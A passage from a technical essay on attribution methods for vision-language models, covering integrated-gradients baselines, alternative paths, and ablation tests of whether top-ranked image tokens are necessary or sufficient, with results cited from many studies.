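$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[x\, g_b + (x - 1)\, g_w\right]$$

A black pixel now gets a score of $-g_w/2$, which is usually not zero. But if the two gradients are equal, as in a linear model, the expression becomes $(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\,g$, and a mid-grey pixel scores zero. The gradients usually differ in a real network, so a mid-grey pixel's score is usually not exactly zero, but it may still be close to it.

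Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternative baselines. One sets every pixel to whichever end of the range is farther from its real value. No pixel can then match its baseline value. However, the resulting image is a kind of high-contrast negative in which the object's outline may still be visible, so it hardly represents missing information.

A blurred baseline is a copy of the photograph with the fine detail removed. This fits most people's idea of an image with the information taken out, but it favours edges and texture. A pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes under blurring, so it gets a small score. The middle of a large black whale would still be black after moderate blurring, so its pixels would get small scores, as they do with a black baseline.

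Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but some of the photograph's pixels will match it by chance and get scores near zero. Averaging the scores over many noise images reduces this effect. The noise can also be centred on the photograph's pixel values, but weak noise leaves the photograph recognisable in the baseline.

The last candidate, called expected gradients, uses real photographs from the training data. It repeatedly picks a random photograph as the baseline and a random point on the path from it, then averages the results. This method isn't blind to any single colour, and it represents a feature's absence by replacing the feature with a typical value. It needs more samples than a single baseline before the scores add up properly. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. One likely reason is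 that a picture's background differs from most other backgrounds, so the distance factor is large there too. If the question is about a common object, such as whether there is a person in the picture, many of the baseline photographs will also contain one, and the scores will measure the evidence for a person relative to those photographs.

Experiments haven't established a best baseline, and Sturmfels and colleagues decline to name one after testing several. They computed scores for 1,000 photographs that the image classifier Inception V4 had classified correctly, then removed the top-ranked pixels. Baselines made of training photographs or uniform noise did better than most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them.

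Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that the ranking of baselines depends on the kind of image. They measured how well the scores picked out regions that people had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what a random ranking would get. On ordinary photographs, plain integrated gradients got 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white averaged, and 0.689 with two random baselines averaged. On photographs of the retina the order was reversed, with 0.833 for black, 0.824 for black and white, and 0.791 for the random baselines. A retinal photograph is a bright disc on a black surround, which may be why black represents absence well there. Agreement with human markings is evidence that scores are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model, but it is enough to show that a baseline chosen on one kind of image may be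 a poor choice for another.

### Baselines for token vectors

Integrated gradients can also run on the token vectors inside the model, where the baseline doesn't have to be an image. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this works well for text, even though no actual word has that vector. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the natural extreme.

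The argument that justifies a zero baseline for words doesn't apply to image tokens. Darcet and colleagues found outlier tokens in dull background patches, with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. The path from zero to such a vector is also about ten times as long, so with the same average gradient along its direction, the token gets about ten times the score. A zero baseline could therefore rank a patch of blank wall first partly because its vector is long. That ranking might still be right, because such tokens can contain information about the whole image.

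A baseline of zeros also causes a numerical problem. Vicuna, like many current language models, rescales every token's vector to a standard size before each attention step. The first attention step therefore gets nearly the same information from a vector at 2% of its full length as from the full vector. That information disappears only very close to zero. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the point nearest the baseline is at 2%, so the sum can miss an abrupt change in the output between zero and 2%. The completeness gap would normally reveal this.

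Another possible baseline is the average image token over many photographs. It treats typical content as absence, so tokens for common things such as sky or grass tend to get small scores. This is useful for finding what distinguishes one image from others, but misleading if the model's answer depends on the grass. The average is also shorter than most of the vectors that went into it, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

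A third option is to run an uninformative image, such as a black one, through the encoder and projector and use its 576 tokens as the baseline. These are at least vectors that the model can produce from an image. This baseline also reduces the black-pixel problem, because the token for part of a black dog contains information from the rest of the photograph. It therefore generally differs from the corresponding token of an all-black image and can get a nonzero score.

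A weaker version of the problem remains for any baseline, though. If $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient for token $i$ along the path, the size of its score has an upper limit:

$$|A_i| \le \lVert e_i - e'_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar g_i \rVert$$

A token close to its baseline vector can get a large score only if the output is very sensitive to that token.

### Where the path starts

The user also has to choose the stage of the model where the straight line is drawn. It can run through the pixels, the patch embeddings that enter the encoder, the vectors that leave the projector, or the vectors at the first block (layer) of the language model. If the two endpoint images are the same, the scores add up to the same total at every stage, but each stage divides that total differently.

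Pixels and patch embeddings are an exception, because they give identical results once the pixel scores in each patch are added up. The embedding of a patch is $p = Wx + b$, where $x$ lists its pixel values, $W$ is the learned matrix, and $b$ contains everything that doesn't depend on the pixels, including the position embedding. If the baseline is the embedding of a black image, $b$ cancels and $p - p' = W(x - x')$. A straight line in pixels is then a straight line in embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is $W^\top$ times the gradient for the embedding, so

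$$(x - x') \cdot W^\top \bar g = W(x - x') \cdot \bar g = (p - p') \cdot \bar g$$

The left side is the sum of the patch's pixel scores, and the right side is the score of its embedding. The black-pixel problem therefore also applies in full at the patch embeddings, where an all-black patch scores exactly 0 against a black image. If the baseline is a vector of zeros instead, $b$ doesn't cancel, so the path scales up the patch's position along with its content, and the score includes the contribution of both.

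Starting the path after the encoder does change the results. Suppose the encoder has moved information about a dog into the token for an empty patch of sky, and the language model gets the information from that token. A path through the pixels gives the credit to the dog's patches, because the information came from their pixels. A path that starts after the projector gives the credit to the sky token, because the language model used that vector. Starting from the pixels or the patch embeddings is therefore better for showing a radiologist which part of a scan mattered, while starting after the projector is better for predicting what happens when image tokens are removed from the language model's input.

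If the path runs through the output of the language model's first block, the question's tokens may already contain information from the image tokens. That information is then counted as the text's contribution. The effect may be small after a single block, but it matters for studies that compare how much a model uses its image and its text.

### What happens between the two ends

Even if both ends of the path are sensible inputs, the points in between may not be. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a fairly ordinary image, the same photograph at half brightness, but the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. Halfway between two token vectors is a vector that the encoder might never produce for any image, and nobody can judge how odd it is by looking at it. Sundararajan and colleagues worried that the Shapley–Shubik method, which mixes input and baseline,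 would run the network on inputs unlike its training data. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the intermediate images in integrated gradients don't belong to the training distribution either. If the network behaves erratically on such inputs, its gradients there still go into the scores.

The points on the path don't contribute equally. In Sturmfels and colleagues' examples, the classifier's output for the correct class rose quickly while the picture was still very dark, then levelled off, so most of the total credit came from barely visible images. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the network handles dim images, and it may handle the full photograph differently.

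The flat part of the path causes a different problem by adding noise to the scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues plotted an example in which the output hardly changed from about 30% of the way to the end. The gradients for individual pixels stayed large over this stretch, but their effects cancelled in the total. Images very close to the path had much higher and much lower outputs, so small changes to irrelevant pixels could have a large effect. The gradients at neighbouring points also resembled each other, so the errors accumulated instead of averaging out, which left speckle in parts of the heatmap that had nothing to do with the object. The completeness check can't detect these errors when they cancel in the total.

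### Two paths that aren't straight

Researchers have tried to reduce these problems by changing the route. Blur Integrated Gradients, introduced by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, works as follows:

1. Blur the photograph until no information is left in it, and take the result as the baseline.
2. Reduce the blur slightly.
3. For each pixel, multiply the gradient by the change in the pixel's value, and add the result to its score.
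4. Repeat until the photograph is sharp.

*Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) contrasts the ordinary path, which scales the image's intensity, with one that progressively blurs the image. Every intermediate point on the blur path is an out-of-focus version of the original photograph. Black objects can also get credit, because heavy blurring turns them into the average colour of their surroundings and they darken again as the image sharpens.

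Guided Integrated Gradients, Kapishnikov and colleagues' own method, lets the network determine the route:

1. Start at an ordinary baseline, such as a black image, and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph, and credit each one with its gradient times the distance it moved.
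4. Compute the gradients again at the new point, and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The method tries to change each pixel while the output is insensitive to it, so that irrelevant pixels receive little accidental credit. This path can stray far from the straight line, so the user can divide the line into segments and require the path to pass through each dividing point, or anchor.

The scores still satisfy completeness, but the method has two drawbacks. Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. The path also depends on the target output, so the scores for "Yes" and "No" come from different paths. Subtracting one set from the other therefore may not give the scores for the difference between the logits, although it does with ordinary integrated gradients.

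Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the methods on two measures. The first is the agreement with human markings described above, here with a black baseline. For the second, they revealed only the highest-scoring regions of the image and measured how quickly the network's confidence recovered, which requires no human judgement. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Agreement with markings, ImageNet photographs | Agreement with markings, retinas | Recovery, ImageNet photographs | Recovery, Open Images photographs |
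|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| Blur | 0.662 | 0.830 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.634 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.701 |

Blurring made little difference on most of these tests and made the results worse on Open Images. The guided path without anchors gave clearly better results on ImageNet but very poor ones on the retinal images. With 20 anchors, it beat the straight path in every column, though sometimes narrowly.

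A further test used round trips from an image to a random point, on to another random point, and back to the image. The researchers argued that every pixel's correct score is zero, since each round trip has a mirror-image trip that would cancel it. Over 10,000 round trips, the mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times as high with straight segments as with guided ones, depending on the network. This is fairly good evidence that the straight path picks up noise.

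All of these experiments scored pixels in convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer, and neither method carries over to image tokens without changes. Blurring is not well defined for a token, which is a vector of 5,120 numbers. Blurring the photograph and running each version through the encoder would be possible, but the tokens would then follow a curve. The guided method would move some of a token's numbers before others, creating vectors even less like real tokens than those on the straight line. Moving each token as a whole would avoid this, but that would be a new method and would need its own tests.

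### Baselines in recent studies

Work on current models has mostly kept the straight-line path and varied the baseline. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* ran the path in 8 steps at the first block of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The baseline replaced the picture with a black image and the user's text with filler (padding) tokens, but kept the formatting tokens around them. The task was to rate how concrete the word "nature" is, and the image was supposed to be irrelevant. Image tokens received 0.2% of the total absolute score when the image was plain white, 4.5% when it was noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% for two real photographs.

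The white image is a useful control. Its pixels are all as far from black as possible, so its tiny share shows that distance from the baseline doesn't produce a large score by itself. The shares for the photographs are harder to interpret. The text gets more than 90% in all four cases, but its baseline removes the whole question, and without the question the model has no reason to produce a rating. If the text had stayed fixed, the image tokens would have received 100% by construction. The target also changed between conditions, because the study explained whichever answer the model gave, which was 3 for the white and noise images and 5 for the photographs. The rise from 0.2% to 9.9% is suggestive, but it comes from a single word.

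Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, used a corrupted version of the real input as the baseline for four models that steer a robot from camera images and written instructions. The path ran from the embeddings of the corrupted observation to those of the original, and the target was the average log-probability of the model's chosen actions. This kind of baseline gives little credit to anything that survives the corruption. For example, if the rough layout of a corridor is still visible, the scores can't show how much the robot depends on that layout.

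The researchers marked the regions that mattered at 200 decision points and checked how much of each heatmap fell inside them. Of the top 1% of pixels by integrated gradients, between 42% and 52% were in the marked regions, depending on the model. A method that perturbs parts of the input and measures the change in the robot's route reached 48% to 66%. For the top half of the pixels, the figure for integrated gradients was 37% to 40%. In one model it fell only from 42% to 40%, so the highest-scoring pixels were hardly more likely to be in the marked regions than the top half as a whole. Makowski and colleagues suspect that gradients weaken as they pass back through such a large model. The choice of baseline could also have contributed.

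Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a baseline should be something the model has learned to treat as missing information. For integrated gradients on their text model, Steerling-8B, they use the vector of a special mask token as the baseline. During training, this token replaces random tokens and the model has to restore the originals, so it constantly sees the mask token where a word is missing. Ordinary language models never learn to interpret zeros or padding this way, so their output at such a baseline may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the absence of information.

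This is a better justification than the one for zeros, but it covers only one end of the path. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states the model was trained on, but the model was trained on the mask token and real words, not on the vectors between them. The argument also doesn't help directly with LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder and language model have no mask token for images. Some image encoders do learn by filling in hidden patches, and their trained mask vector could serve as a baseline at the patch embeddings. Other models would need further training to add one. Madsen and colleagues think their approach can work when introduced at that stage, though with weaker guarantees than when it is used from the start.

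### How much the baseline changes the scores

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the baseline directly in *Visual-TCAV*. Their method applies integrated gradients to the feature maps of a layer in a convolutional network. Each feature map is a grid of values for how strongly one learned detector responds at each place. The method then combines the scores into one number for how much a concept, such as "striped", contributed to a class, such as "zebra". They computed these numbers with three baselines (zeros, the average feature map and random noise) for five concept-class pairs, seven layers and 200 images per pair.

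| Network | Baseline compared with zeros | Mean absolute difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| InceptionV3 | Average | 0.016 | 0.980 |
| InceptionV3 | Noise | 0.027 | 0.969 |
| ResNet50V2 | Average | 0.017 | 0.988 |
| ResNet50V2 | Noise | 0.009 | 0.980 |
| VGG16 | Average | 0.009 | 0.987 |
| VGG16 | Noise | 0.023 | 0.977 |

The differences grew with depth, from 0.005 in the earliest layer to 0.027 in the last for the average baseline, and from 0.008 to 0.047 for noise. The rank correlations stayed at 0.96 or above.

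These numbers are reassuring about concept scores but are much weaker evidence about image tokens. The correlation compares the order of the 200 images by concept score, not the order of places within one image. Two baselines could agree on which zebra photographs are the stripiest and disagree about which part of each photograph mattered. Also, in many of these layers a detector that finds nothing outputs exactly 0, but the numbers in an image token can be positive or negative, and 0 has no such meaning there.

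An easy equivalent test for image tokens is to compute the scores for the same image against several baselines and correlate the token rankings. For a model like LLaVA-1.5, with the path starting after the projector, the encoded tokens of a black image and of a heavily blurred copy make a reasonable pair, because the black baseline is weak on dark objects and the blurred one is weak on smooth areas. If a token ranks high against both, its rank probably isn't due to the choice of baseline. If the two rankings disagree, the disagreement should be reported along with the heatmap.

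## What would show that the top-ranked tokens are necessary or sufficient?

An attribution score describes how the output changes as all the image tokens move together from the baseline to their real values. Someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know what the model would answer without the highlighted tokens, or with only those tokens, which the score doesn't measure. Finding out requires an ablation, which means overwriting tokens with a replacement value, such as zeros or an average token, and running the model again.

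### Defining the two properties

Let $S$ be a set of image tokens, for instance the 50 with the highest scores. The question's words stay in place throughout, and four outputs matter:

| Symbol | Image tokens the model receives |
|---|---|
| $F_{\text{all}}$ | All of them (this output is the intact score) |
| $F_{-S}$ | All except those in $S$ |
| $F_S$ | Only those in $S$ |
| $F_\emptyset$ | None |

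*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties with a tolerance $\epsilon$. The set is sufficient if keeping only $S$ roughly preserves the intact score, and necessary if removing $S$ leaves the model about where it would be with no image at all:

$$\text{sufficient: } |F_{\text{all}} - F_S| \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } |F_{-S} - F_\emptyset| \le \epsilon$$

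Suppose the target is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". It is 4 with the whole image, −2 with no image, 3.5 with only $S$ and −0.5 without $S$. With a tolerance of 1, $S$ is sufficient, because 3.5 is within 1 of 4. It isn't quite necessary, because −0.5 is 1.5 above −2, so the other tokens contain some evidence for "Yes". But removing $S$ changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", and many people would call $S$ necessary for that reason.

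*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses this looser standard, under which only the model's top answer counts. Its examples show that the standard can be easy to meet. A classifier labelled one photograph a washbasin with 0.6 confidence, and a small set of pixels counted as "sufficient" for that label with a confidence of only 0.04. In another photograph, removing a monkey's muzzle changed the label from colobus monkey to guenon, another monkey, so the muzzle was necessary for the exact label but not for recognising a monkey.

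Neither standard is informative if the model can answer from the question alone. $F_\emptyset$ is then about equal to $F_{\text{all}}$, so even an empty set of tokens passes both of the tests that allow a tolerance.

### Measuring them

For necessity, the simplest measure is the drop in the target output, $F_{\text{all}} - F_{-S}$, which is 4.5 in the example. For sufficiency, a common measure is the share of the image's effect that survives:

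$$\text{retained}(S) = \frac{F_S - F_\emptyset}{F_{\text{all}} - F_\emptyset}$$

Here it is 5.5/6, or 92%. Over $N$ images one can also count the answers that flip:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer without } S_n \neq \text{intact answer}\right]$$

The flip rate is easy to understand, but it misses large drops that don't change the answer and counts tiny ones that do. Reporting it with the average drop avoids both problems.

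Separate averages for necessity and sufficiency don't show how often the same tokens are both necessary and sufficient. If keeping only the top-ranked tokens preserves the prediction for 80 of 100 photographs, and removing them changes it for 40, the tokens could have both properties in as few as 20 photographs or as many as 40. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series predictions, therefore defines a joint probability of necessity and sufficiency, along with two conditional probabilities. If both properties hold in 36 photographs, the joint probability is 36%. The probability of sufficiency is 36/40, or 90%, which could mislead readers if reported alone because it covers only the photographs where removing the tokens changes the prediction. The probability of necessity is 36/80, or 45%, because it covers only the photographs where the tokens alone preserve the prediction.

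Some authors use "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe conditional probabilities instead. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that one can measure the sufficiency of $x$ for $y$ by $P(y \mid x)$ and its necessity by $P(x \mid y)$. If nearly all the photographs that a model labels "cow" contain grass, grass is close to necessary in this sense, but removing it might still leave every label unchanged.

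### Deletion and insertion curves

Testing one set requires choosing its size, and a ranking might do well with 50 tokens and badly with 20. The usual solution is to test every size. A deletion curve records the output as tokens disappear in rank order, with the highest first. An insertion curve starts with no image information and adds tokens in the same order. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, summarise such a curve by the area under it. With $n$ tokens and output $F_k$ after $k$ of them,

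$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{F_k + F_{k+1}}{2}$$

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Here is an invented image with four tokens, ranked A, B, C, D:

| Tokens deleted or inserted | Probability of "Yes" after deletion | Probability of "Yes" after insertion |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
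| A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each end point counts half, so the deletion area is (0.45 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05)/4 = 0.425. The insertion area is (0.05 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.45)/4 = 0.675.

Reversing the ranking swaps these numbers. Deleting D, then C, then B leaves the model with the same sets of tokens as inserting A, then B, then C, but in the opposite order. An insertion test is therefore the same as a deletion test that starts from the bottom of the ranking.

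The area is not very sensitive to the top of a ranking, because the first 12 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens take up only 2% of the horizontal axis. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within 12 tokens under one ranking and within 24 under another, the two areas differ by less than 0.02, even though the first set is half the size. Plotting the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale gives small sets more weight.

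### Three models with two tokens

These tests are needed because a high attribution score implies neither necessity nor sufficiency, as three very small models show. Each model takes two tokens, each represented by a single number. The baseline is (0, 0), and ablating a token sets its value to 0.

The first model is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and its input is (1, 1). Along the straight path the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$, so each token's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, which gives each token a score of 1/2. With either token alone, the output is still 1, so each token is sufficient and neither is necessary.

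The second is $x_1 x_2$ with the same input. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the path and averages 1/2. Each token again scores 1/2, but now removing either one reduces the output to 0, so each is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

The third is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, but setting $x_2$ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

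| Model and input | Scores | Both tokens | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | Neither |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have identical scores but opposite ablation results. Ablation gives identical results for the last two models, even though their scores differ. Completeness holds in every row, and the scores correctly describe the straight path. But an ablation evaluates the model at a point off that path, such as (1, 0), and the scores don't measure its output there.

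The same problem arises in activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a language model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains it in terms of logic gates. If a result needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the result, but corrupting only one has no effect. Corrupting components one at a time therefore finds those in an AND gate and misses those in an OR gate, while restoring them does the reverse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends running both tests, and warns against calling a set of components "the" mechanism when another set might work equally well.

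### Duplicated and joint evidence in images

Both patterns can involve any number of tokens. Suppose a dog covers 20 tokens, and any one of them is enough for the model to answer "Yes". A simple model of this is $\min(1, x_1 + \dots + x_{20})$ with every token at 1, which gives each token a score of 1/20. If the model instead needs all 20, as in $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{20}$, each token also scores 1/20, so the heatmap over the dog is evenly coloured in both cases.

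When all 20 tokens carry the same evidence, the deletion curve stays at 1 until the last token is removed, and the insertion curve jumps to 1 when the first is added. Both areas are 0.975. When the model needs all 20 tokens, both curves are at 0 almost throughout, and both areas are 0.025. Every ranking of the tokens gives the same areas in each case, so these areas depend only on the model. One can compare the areas of two rankings for the same model and image, but a deletion area of 0.6 in one model and 0.4 in another doesn't show that the second model's ranking is better.

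When several tokens carry the same evidence, removing only some of them may not change the output, even if they are necessary as a group. In the first case, any one of the 20 tokens is enough to produce the answer, so removing the top ten changes nothing, and only the full set of 20 is necessary. Image tokens are especially prone to this because the encoder spreads information between them, and InternVL-3.5's thumbnails add more duplicates.

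Tokens can be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone. If a model is asked whether the cup is to the left of the laptop, neither the cup's tokens nor the laptop's are likely to be enough for it to answer, but the two groups together may be. Because a group can pass a test of necessity or sufficiency that all its members fail, ablating tokens one at a time can't replace testing them as a group.

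Real models can also behave in ways that neither pattern allows for. In a photograph of a ladybird, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was sufficient for the right label. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (their paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the model labelled the whole photograph a ladybird. So if the top 50 tokens are sufficient, the top 60 may not be, which is a good reason to look at the whole insertion curve.

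If adding tokens to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, then every sufficient set must share at least one token with every necessary set. Otherwise, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the answer would have to both change and stay the same. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves a similar result for outputs that vary by degrees. So if an experiment finds a sufficient set and a necessary set with no tokens in common, it also shows that adding tokens to a sufficient set can change the model's answer.

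### Images with several sufficient sets

Duplicated evidence is common in image classifiers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, but removing that patch didn't lower the network's confidence.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, followed this up by cutting each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searching for minimal sufficient sets. They required at least 90% of the original confidence from the classifier, a convolutional network called VGG. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer. Their most thorough search found only one set in 79% of the photographs if the sets could not overlap, and in 59% if they could share one patch. (The same paper gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per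 photograph, with two as the most common number, which doesn't fit the 79%.)

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, let the regions take any shape, looked for sets with no overlap, and found many more sufficient sets. With the same 90% requirement, 1,871 of 3,923 photographs (48%) had at least two sufficient sets for the classifier ResNet50. When they required only the right label, at any confidence, the figure rose to 92%. The method of Shitole and colleagues found two or more sets in only 30% of the same photographs at the 90% level, so these numbers depend heavily on the search and the threshold. A vision transformer had fewer sets than ResNet50.

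Chockler and colleagues found three separate sufficient regions in one photograph that ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two contained part of the racket. The third was part of the player's shorts, and it produced slightly higher confidence than either of the others. Testing a heatmap that highlighted the racket would have shown that the racket was sufficient, but not that part of the shorts was also sufficient.

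Different types of network combine evidence differently. Jiang and colleagues searched 5,000 photographs for sufficient sets of patches, using 13 classifiers, and then removed patches from those sets. In the convolutional networks, confidence usually fell quickly, but other small sets were also sufficient. In most transformers, the sets were larger and confidence fell gradually. Ordinary transformers averaged between 2,400 and 7,300 reduced sets per photograph that kept at least half of the original confidence, compared with 300 to 600 for conventional convolutional networks. The difference seemed to come mainly from how a network rescales its internal values, not whether it uses attention. LLaVA's image encoder is a transformer of the gradual kind, but its tokens then go through a language model, so LLaVA's deletion curves may look different.

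An image doesn't always have more than one sufficient set. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) used a tool that can find several per image and reports that no image in its medical datasets had more than one.

Brain scans with several haemorrhages are an exception, and they show why necessity needs its own test. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* used a classifier that detects bleeding in CT scans. The sufficient sets in its examples covered one or two haemorrhages in a scan but never all, because one was enough for a positive result. The necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage. A radiologist who saw only the sufficient set might think the classifier had missed the rest.

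The same study tested existing attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on 20 scans. Many of them found small sufficient sets, but none found small necessary ones. A direct search for small necessary sets did find them, so redundancy alone can't explain the failure, and the scores had missed part of the evidence. Results were similar for 100 photographs of smiling faces. Both experiments ranked pixels in a convolutional network, so they suggest that scores for image tokens might have the same problem but don't establish that they do.

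### Testing a ranking or searching for a set

That comparison was possible only because the study included a search as well as rankings. Testing a ranking means taking tokens in the given order and counting how many are needed to pass the test. A search looks for any set that passes and can use the test as a guide. If the top-ranked tokens fail a necessity test, a search can help explain why. If it finds a necessary set of the same size, the ranking missed that set. If it finds none, the evidence is more likely to be duplicated across tokens.

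Either result should be reported with the number of tokens used, since any ranking passes once it includes the whole image. Kelly and Chockler measured how much of an image different rankings needed before the revealed pixels were sufficient for the label. Their own method, which ranks pixels by covering parts of the image, needed about 4% on average, and LIME, an older method of the same general type, needed 14%. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, needed 5% in ResNet50 but about 61% in a transformer called Swin, so a ranking method can do well in one architecture and badly in another.

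EAGLE, a method that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, searches for sets in vision-language models. It divides the picture into about 64 regions and looks for a set $S$ that is sufficient and necessary at once. If $p(S)$ is the probability of the model's original answer when it sees only $S$, and $p(-S)$ is the probability when it sees everything else, the objective for a one-token answer is

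$$p(S) + \left[1 - p(-S)\right]$$

For longer answers, EAGLE sums this over the chosen output tokens. It searches greedily, repeatedly adding whichever region raises the objective most, and ranks the regions in the order it adds them.

In the two-token examples, this objective gives credit for both duplicated and joint evidence. A single token scores 1 + 0 in the first model, where it is sufficient, and 0 + 1 in the second, where it is necessary. An irrelevant token would score 0 in both models. Since the total is 1 in either case, one has to look at the two parts separately to know which property a region has.

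Chen and colleagues tested each half of the objective on captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table also includes iGOS++, whose predecessor uses integrated gradients to search for a mask over the image.

| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| EAGLE, sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| EAGLE, necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| EAGLE, both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
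| iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 |

Searching only for sufficiency gave nearly the best insertion area and the worst deletion area in the table. This is evidence from a vision-language model that a ranking can do very well on one test and poorly on the other. EAGLE's lead over iGOS++ is less surprising, because EAGLE's search optimises almost exactly what the two areas measure.

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE on wrong answers about whether an object was in the picture, removing regions until the answer was right. In LLaVA-1.5-7B this took 8% of the regions on average, compared with 48% for iGOS++. Removing those few regions was evidently enough to correct the answer, but they may not have caused the mistake, because a search that tries thousands of combinations may find one that changes the answer by disrupting the model in some unrelated way. Jiang and colleagues mention this risk for masks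 in general, and use coarse patches partly to avoid it. Computing the ranking before running any ablations also avoids it, because the ablation results can't influence the ranking.

Searching also takes much more computation. Ordering 64 regions requires EAGLE to evaluate 2,080 candidate sets, and ordering all 576 of LLaVA's tokens separately would require 166,176. Greedy search can also fail to identify the relevant tokens at its first step. Suppose the answer requires either tokens 1 and 2 together or tokens 3 and 4 together, as in $\min(1, x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4)$ with every token at 1. No single token is sufficient or necessary, so all four score 0 at the first step, the same as irrelevant tokens. Integrated gradients gives each of the four a score of 1/4 and irrelevant tokens 0, so it finds the right tokens with less computation, though real models rarely have such sharp thresholds.

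*Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), falls between the two approaches. It learns a single ranking whose top tokens are meant to be sufficient at every size:

1. Start with a score of 0 for every token.
2. Pick a random number $k$.
3. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with larger weights for higher scores.
4. Mix each token with an uninformative version of itself according to its weight, and run the model.
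5. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the output moves closer to the desired one, then go back to step 2.

All the scores start equal, so each of the $n$ tokens gets the weight $k/n$. This mixture lies on the straight line that integrated gradients uses. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores equal the integrated gradients scores minus their mean, apart from how each point on the path is weighted. Further training gives tokens different weights, so the model also runs on mixtures away from the line, and the integrated gradients scores contain no information about its behavior there.

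They tried this on a vision transformer with 196 patch tokens and a photograph of a dog and a cat. The target was the logit of "basenji", a breed of dog, minus the logit of "Siamese cat", which was 8.14 − 7.59 = 0.55 for the intact photograph. They replaced each ablated patch with its average colour. Keeping only the top 2% of patches (three or four) was enough to make "basenji" the most probable class. The area under the curve of the retained share, on a logarithmic scale, was 5.2, higher than for any of the four other methods compared, which did not include integrated gradients. The retained share can go well above 1 because removing the cat can push the difference between the logits past 0.55.

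This result comes from a single photograph, and the method trained on that photograph for an objective close to the one the curve measures. Arora and colleagues take the result only as a sign that the method works on vision transformers. They also measured only sufficiency. If the rest of the dog contains the same evidence, removing those three or four patches might not change the label.

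## How should tokens be removed, and does the choice change the result?

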